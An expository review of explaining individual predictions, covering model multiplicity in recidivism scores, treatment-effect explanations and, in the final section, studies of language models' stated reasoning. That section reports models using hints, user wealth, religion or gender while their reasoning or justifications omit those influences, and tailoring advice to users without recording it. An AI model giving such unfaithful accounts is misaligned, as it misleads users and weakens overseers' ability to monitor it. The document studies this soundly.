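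The method can underestimate instability when the original sample is small or unrepresentative, since every new sample comes from it. It also doesn't account for the choices of features and technique that differed between the models in the previous examples. An unstable model can still be useful. Offering statins to everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold may reduce heart disease in the population even if many individual predictions are unstable, so a policymaker could reasonably approve a model whose prediction for one patient deserves little weight.

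### How often do equally good models disagree?

Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which machine learning researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured this for prisoners in Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Its scores can influence decisions on parole and prison conditions. The researchers used the records of 17,542 releases to build 78 alternative models that predict whether a person will return to prison for a new crime within five years. All 78 are readable because they just add up points for a person's features. They had almost the same accuracy on the training data, and almost the same gaps in error rates between demographic groups.

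Two models chosen at random from the 78 gave the same prediction 91% of the time for 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of these people, and most of the disagreement was about people close to the threshold.

Agreement could have been much lower. The paper proves that it has a lower limit, which is roughly $1 - 2L(1-L)$ for a large set of models that are wrong about a share $L$ of people on average. Similar models in the study were wrong about 35% of people, which puts the limit at about 55%. The models agreed more often than this because they tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement should not reassure the people concerned. If each model was wrong about 35% of people, and they disagreed about only 30%, then all 78 must have been wrong together about at least 5%.

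The result may also be unusually favourable. Singh and Castillo note that earlier studies found substantial multiplicity in benchmark data such as COMPAS. They required every model to have similar error rates across groups and never to raise a person's predicted risk because of progress in rehabilitation, which leaves less room for predictions to differ. Even if all 78 models agree about a prisoner, a model that nobody has built might give a different prediction.

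One proposal for the disputed cases is to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models produces, in line with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43% for a typical single model. But it missed 31% of those who did return, compared with 17% for the single model. Part of the improvement arose because people who returned to prison were overrepresented in the training data, so the models tended to predict too many returns. Still, under this policy the consequences of the models' disagreement fall on the institution, which chose to use a model, rather than on the prisoner.

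### The same prediction for different reasons

Two models can make the same prediction about a person for different reasons. A second model might differ from the drug model by using marker B in type I disease and marker A in type II. Both models would recommend the drug for Ana, because both her markers are high, but her Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25, 0) in the original and (0.25, 0.75, 0) in the second. Lowering marker A would reverse the original model's recommendation but not the second model's.

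If 90% of patients have both markers high or both low, the two models agree about those patients. If each model is right about half of the other 10%, they are equally accurate. The explanation Ana's doctor receives would then depend on which model the hospital happened to buy, and either explanation would be faithful to its model.

The points for the same feature also varied widely between the prison models, even though their predictions mostly agreed. In one model, a man's high predicted risk might therefore come largely from his age when he first offended, and in another from his lack of education. Of the two, he can change only his education, and a later model might give that less weight.

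Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this effect comes from chance during training. A neural network usually starts with random weights, sees the training cases in random order, and may have some of its units randomly switched off at each step (dropout). They trained sets of 100 networks in which only one of these random factors varied, and further sets in which all three did. They then compared the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin (between 0.1 and 3 percentage points) of the best.

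The first measure, *ambiguity*, is the share of cases on which at least two of these networks disagree. It reached about 50% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and was typically below 20% for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. A case counts as ambiguous even if 99 networks agree and one doesn't, so these figures overstate how often two particular networks would disagree.

The second measure covers only pairs of networks that make the same prediction. If $I_k$ and $I'_k$ are the sets of the $k$ features with the highest attributions in the two networks, the overlap is

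$$S_k = \frac{|I_k \cap I'_k|}{k}.$$

An overlap of 1 means that the networks share all their top features, and 0 means that they share none. On the three tabular datasets, networks with different starting weights generally overlapped less than those that differed only in the order of cases or in dropout. This difference was smaller for images. A stricter accuracy requirement barely changed the overlap for images, so choosing only the most accurate networks would not have made the explanations more consistent.

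The tables in this study described spoken letters, handwritten digits and artificial waveforms, so overlap may be different for data about patients or borrowers. Low overlap also doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside, because attribution methods are unstable. But the researchers found similar patterns with all four attribution methods they tried.

### Using disagreement to improve the models

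Roth and colleagues argue that we don't have to accept two equally accurate models that disagree substantially, because the disagreement shows where at least one of them is wrong. Suppose one model gives 100 out of 1,000 patients a risk of 30%, while another gives the same 100 a risk of 10%. We can't observe each patient's risk, but we can count how many of the 100 have the outcome. If 12 do, the first model's predictions for this group are 18 percentage points too high on average, and subtracting 18 points from them makes the model more accurate.

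In general, let the group contain a share $\mu$ of the population, and let $\Delta$ be the actual rate in the group minus the model's average prediction. Adding $\Delta$ to the model's prediction for everyone in the group lowers its mean squared error by exactly

$$\mu\,\Delta^2,$$

which in the example is $0.1 \times 0.18^2 = 0.00324$. The procedure, called Reconcile, then looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces the error of one model by at least a minimum amount and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. When it does, the two models differ by more than a chosen margin $\epsilon$ for less than a chosen share $\alpha$ of people. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) applies the procedure to five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, both to choose between competing models and to reduce their disagreement.

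This is a strong reply to the idea that multiplicity is unavoidable, but it has limits. The number of fresh cases needed to guarantee agreement grows in proportion to $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$. Roth and colleagues call this number remarkably small because it doesn't depend on the models' complexity. But if $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are both 5%, the expression comes to 3.2 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst case, and real models may need much less data, but few hospitals could rely on the guarantee. A margin of 5 points would also be useless for a threshold of 2%.

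The corrections can also make a model harder to explain. A scoring system is no longer readable once its output depends on where its predictions differed from a second model's. The procedure compares only predictions, so two reconciled models can still give the same risk estimate for different reasons.

Roth and colleagues also stress that the procedure guarantees that the models agree, not that they are right. They discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. But because few people are in his position, an institution can feasibly refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favourable to them.

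### Choosing the groups that matter

Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability is the output of a method that describes a situation and turns the description into a number. There is no true risk for it to match. What makes such numbers useful is calibration on groups that somebody cares about, in the sense that the predictions for a group add up to the number of outcomes in it:

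$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the outcome occurs for person $i$ and 0 if not. One should therefore decide which groups matter and choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on them. A hospital that tests only people with a risk above 2% needs to know how many of the people below that line will have a thrombosis, and it can check this on past patients.

This works well for an institution that makes thousands of similar decisions. It is less helpful to a woman deciding once whether to have preventive breast surgery, and Höltgen accepts that one can't expect calibration on so few decisions. A good record on other patients still gives her some reason to take a high predicted risk seriously. But as Roth and colleagues note, two models can be calibrated on the same large set of groups and still disagree about many individuals. Choosing the groups therefore narrows the range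 of defensible predictions, but not always to one. The choice also depends on whose interests count, and the hospital and the patient may want different groups.

### What an explanation should disclose

An explanation of a risk should start by stating that the figure is conditional on the features the model used, and on which patients it was trained on and when. "Your risk is 11%" leaves this out, and a patient with an unusual condition that the model doesn't include has good reason to ask about it.

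An explanation should also indicate how much the prediction could vary. Riley and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers quantify this uncertainty. They describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the other plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which would change his decision. Knowing that his risk can't be placed clearly above or below 5% may be more useful to him than a list of the features behind the 5.1%.

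Riley and colleagues consulted a member of a patient group, who considered it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty in individual predictions but added that some may not want the details. Riley and colleagues don't recommend presenting this uncertainty to every patient by default. Many people may only need to hear whether other good models would have led to the same decision. But a prisoner's lawyer would want to know if 50 of the 78 models predicted a return to prison and 28 did not.

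The reasons need a similar qualification. Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting how often each feature is among the most important across equally good models. This helps a doctor who wants to learn about the disease, since a reason that appears in only one model may be an accident of training. But someone contesting a decision needs the reasons from the model the institution actually used, even if no other model shares them. Averaging those reasons with the ones from 77 other models would hide what the person wants to challenge.

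## What must be explained when the output is advice on what to do?

Even if every accurate model gave Ana the same score for the same reasons, her doctor still wouldn't know whether the drug would help her. Advice to take a drug depends on comparing what would happen with and without it, and only one of these will ever happen. An explanation of a single predicted outcome therefore can't justify the advice.

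### Potential outcomes

Let $Y(1)$ be the outcome a patient would have with a treatment, and $Y(0)$ the outcome the same patient would have without it. These are the patient's *potential outcomes*, and the *treatment effect* is the difference $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Once the patient takes the treatment, nobody can observe $Y(0)$. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* that estimating treatment effects needs special methods because the data don't contain the treatment effect for any patient.

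Researchers therefore usually estimate the *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE), which is the average effect among people with the same features $x$:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,].$$

The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is a group average, although people often describe it as an individual effect. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with identical features would have a heart attack without treatment, and 22 would have one with it. The CATE is then −8 percentage points. The treatment might prevent eight heart attacks and cause none, or it might prevent all 30 and cause 22 in other patients. Even a very large trial couldn't distinguish these cases, because each patient's outcome is observed either with treatment or without it, but not both.

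*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) treats this as another form of the reference class problem, since the estimated effect depends on which features define the group. It cites a comparison of three tools for predicting heart disease, in which the choice of tool changed the advice on aspirin for at least 60% of the patients who might receive the drug. The tools predict risk rather than benefit, so the example shows unstable advice more than unstable effect estimates. The paper proposes using the Reconcile procedure on treatment effects as well. This would probably need more data than reconciling risks, because checking a disputed group means comparing treated and untreated people within it.

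### What must hold for the data to reveal an effect

Feuerriegel's group lists three standard assumptions. First, the treatment must be the same for everyone, and treating one patient must not affect another's outcome, a condition many vaccines violate. Second, every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it (*positivity*). If doctors never give a drug to people over 80, their records contain no evidence about its effect at that age, though a model will still produce an estimate. Third, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes (*unconfoundedness*).

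A randomised trial ensures unconfoundedness by assigning treatments by chance, but in ordinary medical records this assumption can easily fail. Suppose that half of the patients are frail, but the records don't mention it. Without treatment, the risk of a heart attack is 50% for frail patients and 10% for the others, and treatment lowers both figures by 8 percentage points. If doctors treat three quarters of the frail patients and a quarter of the others, 32% of treated patients have a heart attack, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The treatment therefore appears harmful, even though it helps everyone. Even a perfect explanation of how a model reached this conclusion would not reveal the mistake.

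Changing one feature and leaving the others as they are, as a counterfactual search usually does, can also be a mistake. Feuerriegel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts diabetes from smoking and body mass index. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the input leaves body mass index the same, but a person who stops smoking may gain weight. The new output shows how the model responds to a different input, not what would happen to the patient.

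### Reasons for the risk and reasons for the benefit

Suppose a patient's risk of a heart attack without treatment is 30% if the patient is old and 10% otherwise. Treatment lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, but only if the patient has a certain marker.

| Patient | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no marker | 10% | 10% | none |
| Young, marker | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
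| Old, no marker | 30% | 30% | none |
| Old, marker | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

If half of all patients are old, half have the marker, and the two are independent, the average untreated risk is 20% and the average benefit is 4 points. An old patient with the marker has an untreated risk of 30%, with Shapley values of 10 points for age and zero for the marker. The same patient's benefit is 8 points, with Shapley values of zero for age and 4 points for the marker. Both explanations are correct, although they attribute the risk and the benefit to different features.

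A doctor who mistakes the explanation of the risk for the reason for the advice will conclude that old people should have the treatment. With 100 patients of each kind, treating the 200 old patients prevents eight heart attacks, while treating the 200 with the marker prevents 16. A hospital makes the same mistake if it recommends the treatment to everyone with a risk above 20%.

Risk is sometimes a better guide to benefit. If the treatment instead removed a quarter of everyone's risk, old patients' risk would fall by 7.5 percentage points and young patients' by 2.5, and age would explain both the risk and the benefit. A risk model can't show whether a treatment works this way.

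Medical researchers call a feature *prognostic* if it predicts the outcome with or without treatment, and *predictive* if it predicts the benefit of treatment. A feature can be both. The term "predictive" is confusing because prognostic features also predict something, namely the outcome, so "benefit features" is clearer.

The patient may want to know the risk under each option as well as the difference between them. Reducing a risk from 30% to 22% and reducing it from 10% to 2% are both improvements of 8 percentage points, but the remaining risks are very different. Feuerriegel's team notes that predicted outcomes under each option can help with such decisions, although they are often harder to estimate than the treatment effect.

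Nor does a model that predicts outcomes well necessarily predict the benefit well. A common approach is to train one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtract. Solano, Van Horn and Jaki (2026), in *Evaluating Predictive Modeling Strategies for Predicting Individual Treatment Effects in Precision Medicine*, break down the mean squared error of the result as

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{benefit}} = \text{MSE}_t + \text{MSE}_c - 2\,\text{bias}_t\,\text{bias}_c,$$

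where $t$ and $c$ stand for the treated and untreated (control) models, and the bias is how far a model's predictions are too high or too low on average. If both models overstate the risk by 3 points, these errors cancel. If one overstates it by 3 points and the other understates it by 3, the benefit is wrong by 6, and a true benefit of 8 points looks like 2 or 14.

In a comparison of more than 30 methods on simulated trials, simple models that keep their coefficients small, such as ridge and lasso regression, did consistently well. Flexible models did better only with strong signals and enough patients. The main simulations made the benefit a weighted sum of the features, which suits the simple models, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a complicated model must be better at personalising treatment.

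### Risk scores assume the usual care

So far, "risk" has meant the risk without treatment. Many risk scores don't predict that, because they are fitted to data from patients who received whatever care their doctors thought appropriate.

Suppose doctors already treat everyone with the marker. Old patients with the marker then have a recorded risk of 22%, and old patients without it 30%. A model trained on these records will predict a lower risk for patients with the marker, and a SHAP explanation will show the marker as protective. If the hospital then treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%, it will withdraw the treatment from everyone who benefits from it and give it to old patients who gain nothing.

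*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The predicted risk was lower because these patients had received more aggressive and effective care. A doctor couldn't learn this from a list of important features.

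Loreaux's team trained a neural network on records of 18,335 intensive care stays to predict which of 13 treatments a patient will receive and whether the patient will die there. Two of the patients were men in their eighties who had just had heart bypass surgery, and both had predicted risks of death in the lowest tenth. The network predicted that one would need diuretics and that the other would need a blood transfusion, extra fluids and drugs to raise his blood pressure. A doctor who saw only the second man's low risk might think he needed little attention.

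These forecasts describe the care that a score assumes, but not how much higher the risk would be without that care. Loreaux and colleagues had not yet tested whether the forecasts help clinicians.

### Explaining models of the benefit

The obvious remedy is to explain a model that estimates the benefit. To test whether such explanations find the right features, researchers need data in which they already know which features determine the benefit. In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues took the features from four real datasets and simulated the treatments and outcomes. A fifth of the features affected the outcome in the same way with or without treatment. Two fifths affected it only with treatment or only without, so these determined the benefit. The remaining features had no effect.

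The researchers trained several neural networks to estimate the benefit and computed attributions $a_i(x)$ using a gradient-based method. If $P$ is the set of benefit features, the score for a network is the average over test cases of

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in P} |a_i(x)|}{\sum_i |a_i(x)|}.$$

A perfect score is 1, while attributions spread evenly over all features would score about 0.4.

Scores fell for every type of network as the benefit features became weaker relative to the prognostic ones, because the networks increasingly treated prognostic features as benefit features. This is worrying, since researchers often assume that benefit signals in real data are much weaker than prognostic signals. Scores also fell when the effects were nonlinear. On one dataset, no network scored much above 0.5 even under favourable conditions.

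The worst explanations came from networks that take the treatment as an ordinary input and estimate its benefit by comparing the outputs with and without it. Yet when the benefit signal was very weak, these networks had the smallest errors in the estimated benefit. They tended to predict a benefit near zero, which was nearly right for everyone, without having learned who benefits more. A low error is therefore not evidence that a model has identified the factors that determine who benefits.

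Scores also depended on how the simulated doctors chose whom to treat, and fell most when the doctors already tended to treat the people who would benefit most. This is probably because the treated and untreated groups then each contain few people unlike the rest of their group, which leaves a network little to compare. Records from doctors who personalise treatment well may therefore be less useful for learning why their choices were right.

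*Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers* (Svensson, Hermansson and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to apply SHAP to models that estimate benefit. One can compute SHAP values for the estimated benefit directly, but this is slow with many features. It is easier with methods that produce a single model of the benefit. Otherwise, one can train a new tree-based model to predict the estimated benefits and explain that model instead, though this adds another approximation.

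Subtracting the SHAP values of separate models for treated and untreated patients tends to exaggerate prognostic features. The subtraction is valid arithmetic, but the two models make different errors. If the untreated model estimates that old age adds 20 points to the risk and the treated model estimates 16, the difference implies that old patients benefit by 4 points more. Age then gets a Shapley value of 2 points for an old patient, half as much as the marker, although it has no effect on the true benefit.

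In one of their simulations, the two-model approach gave its highest average SHAP value, 0.270, to a feature that was only prognostic. The strongest true predictor of treatment benefit got 0.237. A single model with the treatment as an input ranked the features correctly, even though that approach did worst in the tests by Crabbé and colleagues. One simulated dataset is weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that no approach is reliably best.

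An explanation may reproduce a model's estimates of benefit almost perfectly and still reveal little about the true benefit. In *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist (2026) divide the estimates of a *causal forest*, a popular tree-based method for estimating treatment effects, into contributions from single features and pairs of features. In a simulation with correlated features, their explanation accounted for 96% of the variation in the forest's estimates, but the forest captured only about 40% of the variation in the true effects. SHAP reproduced the forest's estimates equally well but was somewhat worse at recovering the separate contributions.

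Explanations of this kind also start from the average effect, which may be the most important thing to mention. Patinier and colleagues analysed a US survey that asked some people whether the country spends too much on welfare, and others whether it spends too much on assistance to the poor. In the first group, 48% said it did, compared with 11% in the second. Political views accounted for 52% of the variation in the estimated effect of the wording, but the effect differed by only about 5 points between conservatives and liberals, and was large for both. Similarly, if a drug helps nearly everybody, the honest answer to a patient who asks why her doctor recommends it is that it works for most people, which a list of her features would hide.

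*Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning* (2023) describes SHAP explanations of estimated effects as useful to readers but questions whether SHAP suits causal forests at all. Small datasets can also produce spurious reasons. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether a feature contributes to differences in benefit. These tests can also help a hospital decide whether the feature is worth measuring in future patients.

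### A separate rule for each patient

An *individualised treatment rule* takes in a patient's features and returns a recommended treatment. Usually, the same rule applies to everyone and only the recommendation varies. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen, 2026) proposes giving each patient their own rule, a short formula that imitates a black-box model for patients with similar features.

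They applied the method to 1,819 women with breast cancer who had started taking either tamoxifen or an aromatase inhibitor. Both are hormone treatments that can harm the liver. They aimed to choose the drug after which AST, an enzyme that signals liver damage, would rise least.

The first step is to train a neural network to predict the change in AST from a woman's features and her drug. For women outside the training data, the network accounted for 91% of the variation, compared with 78% for a linear model.

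The method next creates many artificial patients similar to the woman. To avoid the impossible combinations of blood values that LIME can produce, it uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn to compress a patient's features into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Changing the compressed numbers slightly before reconstruction gives artificial patients whose features fit together. The method then assigns each artificial patient one of the two drugs at random, and the original network predicts that patient's change in AST.

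Finally, the method fits several linear formulas to these predictions, because even similar patients may respond in different ways. Another network, the *gating network*, learns which formula suits which patient and selects one for the woman herself. Each formula has the form

$$\hat Y \approx \beta_1^{\top} H_0 + (\beta_2^{\top} H_1)\,T.$$

$H_0$ contains the prognostic features, and $H_1$ contains the features that influence the difference between the drugs. $T$ is 1 for tamoxifen and 0 for an aromatase inhibitor, so the part in brackets is the predicted difference between them. A negative value favours tamoxifen. Everything before the brackets cancels out of the comparison. The formula therefore separates the reasons for the advice from the reasons for the prediction, which an ordinary LIME explanation doesn't do.

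On 454 test patients, the formulas' predictions differed from the network's by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.54 for LIME. In the simulations, the benefit followed a different linear formula in each of four regions, which is exactly the structure the method is designed to find. The method chose the better treatment for over 99% of patients when the formulas had the right form and about 98% when they had the wrong form. LIME chose it for about 88% and 95% in the same two cases.

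The evidence that the advice is better for patients is much weaker. The method recommended tamoxifen to 426 of the 454 women. To estimate the average change in AST if everyone followed the advice, the researchers used the women who had taken the recommended drug, weighted to represent the rest. The estimate was −2.92 for the local rules and −2.80 for the network they imitate. An imitation is unlikely to give better advice than the original, so the difference may well be chance. Only about a quarter of the women had taken tamoxifen, so these estimates depend on little more than a hundred people, and the paper reports them without margins of error.

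The data also come from ordinary care, so the advice relies on unconfoundedness. The advice was designed to limit a liver enzyme, not to prevent the cancer from returning. The researchers chose a setting in which many patients can expect similar survival on either drug, but a woman who receives this advice still needs to know what it is meant to achieve.

### One rule for everyone, or one for each patient?

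Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues argue that a single rule can miss important differences between patients. They cite a study of women taking tamoxifen, in which those who converted the drug into its active form unusually slowly or unusually fast were more likely to die of breast cancer (hazard ratios of 2.59 and 4.52). A linear rule with one coefficient for conversion speed can't represent this pattern. But "consider another drug if conversion is unusually slow or fast" can, and it is also a single, readable rule. The example therefore counts against linear rules, not against using one rule for everyone. The study also included only women taking tamoxifen, so it doesn't show that slow or fast converters would do better on another drug.

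Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026), in *B-SLIM*, take the opposite approach, with one readable formula for everyone's benefit. Their model has the form

$$y = \mu(x) + u\,\tau(x) + \text{noise}, \qquad \tau(x) = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk} x_j x_k,$$

where $u$ encodes the treatment. The prognostic part $\mu$ can be as complicated as necessary, because it cancels when one compares treatments. Only the benefit $\tau$ has to be simple, and the method shrinks unimportant coefficients towards zero. In the heart attack example, the formula for the benefit would need just one term, for the marker.

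They applied it to two trials of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, using the change in long-term blood sugar after a year as the outcome. Race, initial blood sugar and age contributed most to differences in the drug's effect. The drug lowered blood sugar more in people who started with a high level, and less in older people. The estimated reduction was also larger for Black participants than for white ones. Because there is a single formula, a regulator can see that race affects the predicted benefit and ask whether it should. In the breast cancer study, race and marital status had large coefficients in one patient's rule, while another's relied mainly on blood tests. If each woman saw only her own rule, it would be much harder to object to the use of race or marital status.

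A single formula can also be badly wrong. Balci and colleagues simulated a benefit that rises steeply with a blood value and then levels off. Intervals that should have contained the true benefit 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with 250 patients, but only 42% of the time with 3,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong curve. With a flexible model, the figure stayed close to 95%. Even so, the single formula ranked patients by benefit almost perfectly. It would help a hospital choose which patients should get a scarce drug, but not help a patient decide whether the benefit outweighs the side effects.

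Balci's team suggests checking the predictions by taking a new randomised sample, grouping patients by predicted benefit, and comparing the treated and untreated patients in each group. If the single formula passes and a flexible model does no better, the formula is preferable, in line with Rudin's case for readable models, and two patients who receive different advice can see why. If the flexible model is clearly better, a local rule is a reasonable way to explain its advice, provided the patient's doctor also learns how closely the rule matches the model.

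The breast cancer study isn't strong evidence for separate rules. The comparison method, a causal forest, recommended tamoxifen to all 454 women, with an estimated average change in AST of −2.73. The local rules improved on this by 0.19 units, while the standard deviation of the change in AST across women was 22.6.

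## Can a language model explain the advice it gives to one person?

The models discussed so far return a score or a recommendation that somebody else has to explain. A *language model*, a neural network trained to continue text, can write its own explanation. If Ana describes her test results to one and asks whether to take the drug, she will get advice with reasons in plain English. But she can't tell from reading the reasons whether they affected the advice.

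Many recent models write out *stated reasoning*, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer because a language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. A *self-explanation* is a justification the model writes when asked for one. If the model writes it after the answer, it can't have affected that answer. An *attribution graph* is a diagram researchers draw of the internal computation behind one answer.

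### Testing stated reasoning with hints

Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and researchers ask the same questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If 200 answers change to the one the hint suggests, the hint presumably caused those changes. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the model scores 25%. The other 800 cases don't count, because the hint may not have affected those answers.

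In 2025, Chen and others at the AI company Anthropic ran this test with six types of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so length is not a reason to trust an explanation. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

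Young used the same types of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The scores also depended on how the cases were classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers that followed it, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of the mentions.

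Hints of this kind are artificial, and a model might behave better without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with nothing added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

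### Advice tailored to the user

An assistant that personalises its advice is supposed to use personal details, so the useful question is whether its reasoning records that it did. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in something retrieved with a tool, such as the user's email. This evidence was either a plain summary of the views or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

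If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and $V$ is the share of those answers whose reasoning records a decision to tailor them, then the share that follow the preference without any such record is

$$F(1 - V).$$

For example, if half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this for 40% of those answers, then 30% of all answers match the user's views without the reasoning showing why.

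All 15 models mentioned the tailoring in their reasoning less often when the evidence of the user's preference came through a tool rather than a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. Some of the unmentioned cases may not be tailoring, because an answer can match a user's views for other reasons. Still, an assistant with access to someone's inbox learns about that person mainly through tools and inference, the conditions in which the models mentioned tailoring least often.

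In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured how much personal details can change advice about money. They invented 32 users, half of them wealthy and half in financial trouble, and balanced their other characteristics across the two groups. Given identical requests, thirteen models recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to these users from fixed lists of 200 options. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

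A wealthy traveller may well prefer a better seat, but some models steered users by wealth even when the user asked for the cheapest option. Hiding the user's financial details largely removed the gap for flights. Hiding only the user's employment widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model relied more on the remaining financial information.

The models gave a reason for each suggestion, but a reason can be true without revealing that the user's wealth influenced the choice. "It arrives in time for your meeting" may be true of both a $91 flight and a $601 one. To discover the influence, a user would need to see what the same model recommends to a poorer person with the same request.

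Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of comparison for decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program proposes details that might matter, adds or removes each one, and looks for those that change decisions but are rarely given as a justification in the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

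The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed, but this probably understates how often the model disclosed a real influence. The reported p-value implies that about 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 changes against it were due to chance, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves around 90 that religion caused. The reasoning cited religion in about 44 cases, which could be nearly half of those 90. An applicant who reads one refusal still can't tell whether religion changed the outcome.

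### Do the stated reasons make a difference?

Adding a detail can reveal that the model left out a reason, but it doesn't show whether the reasons the model gave mattered. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested such reasons with six models and 150 medical exam questions. They deleted each clinical concept a model had cited, such as a heart defect, and asked the question again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, and they call the concepts that made no difference post-hoc rationalisations.

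This conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect explanation can fail the test. "Both markers are high" is a sufficient reason for Ana's recommendation, but she would still get the drug if her marker B were low. Similarly, five symptoms may all point to the same disease when any four would be enough for a diagnosis.

The cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%), and less often for easy questions than for hard ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models used shortcuts on the questions they got right. Redundant evidence could also explain the pattern, because an easy question may contain more evidence than the model needs. And when a model has low confidence in an answer, almost any edit may change it.

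Pairs of models agreed on 81% of the answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This is weak evidence that the models reasoned differently, because even a single model's repeated answers to the same question shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. A patient who asks the same model twice may well get the same advice with largely different reasons.

### Justifications written after the answer

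In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven language models to choose one of five invented family doctors for a patient and briefly explain why. They randomised each doctor's patient rating, fee, name and other details to measure the effect of each. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased a doctor's chance of being chosen by 31.4 percentage points. Names suggesting a woman added 2.5 points, and names suggesting a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor added 1.3 to 2.9 points compared with names suggesting a white doctor. Being first on the list helped as much as charging $11 less per visit.

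The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in at most 0.03% of their reasons. Even perfectly faithful reasons would rarely mention them, because gender and ethnicity change only a few percent of choices, but that is still far more than 0.03%. Six of the seven models were small open-weight ones and the other was GPT-4o-mini, so these figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's explanations of its own predictions are unlikely to come from introspection. The model generates them by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it made the prediction. The paper also argues that existing tests may not suit language models, because a model's answer can change with trivial differences in wording. If an answer changes after a researcher adds a hint, the content of the hint may not be the cause.

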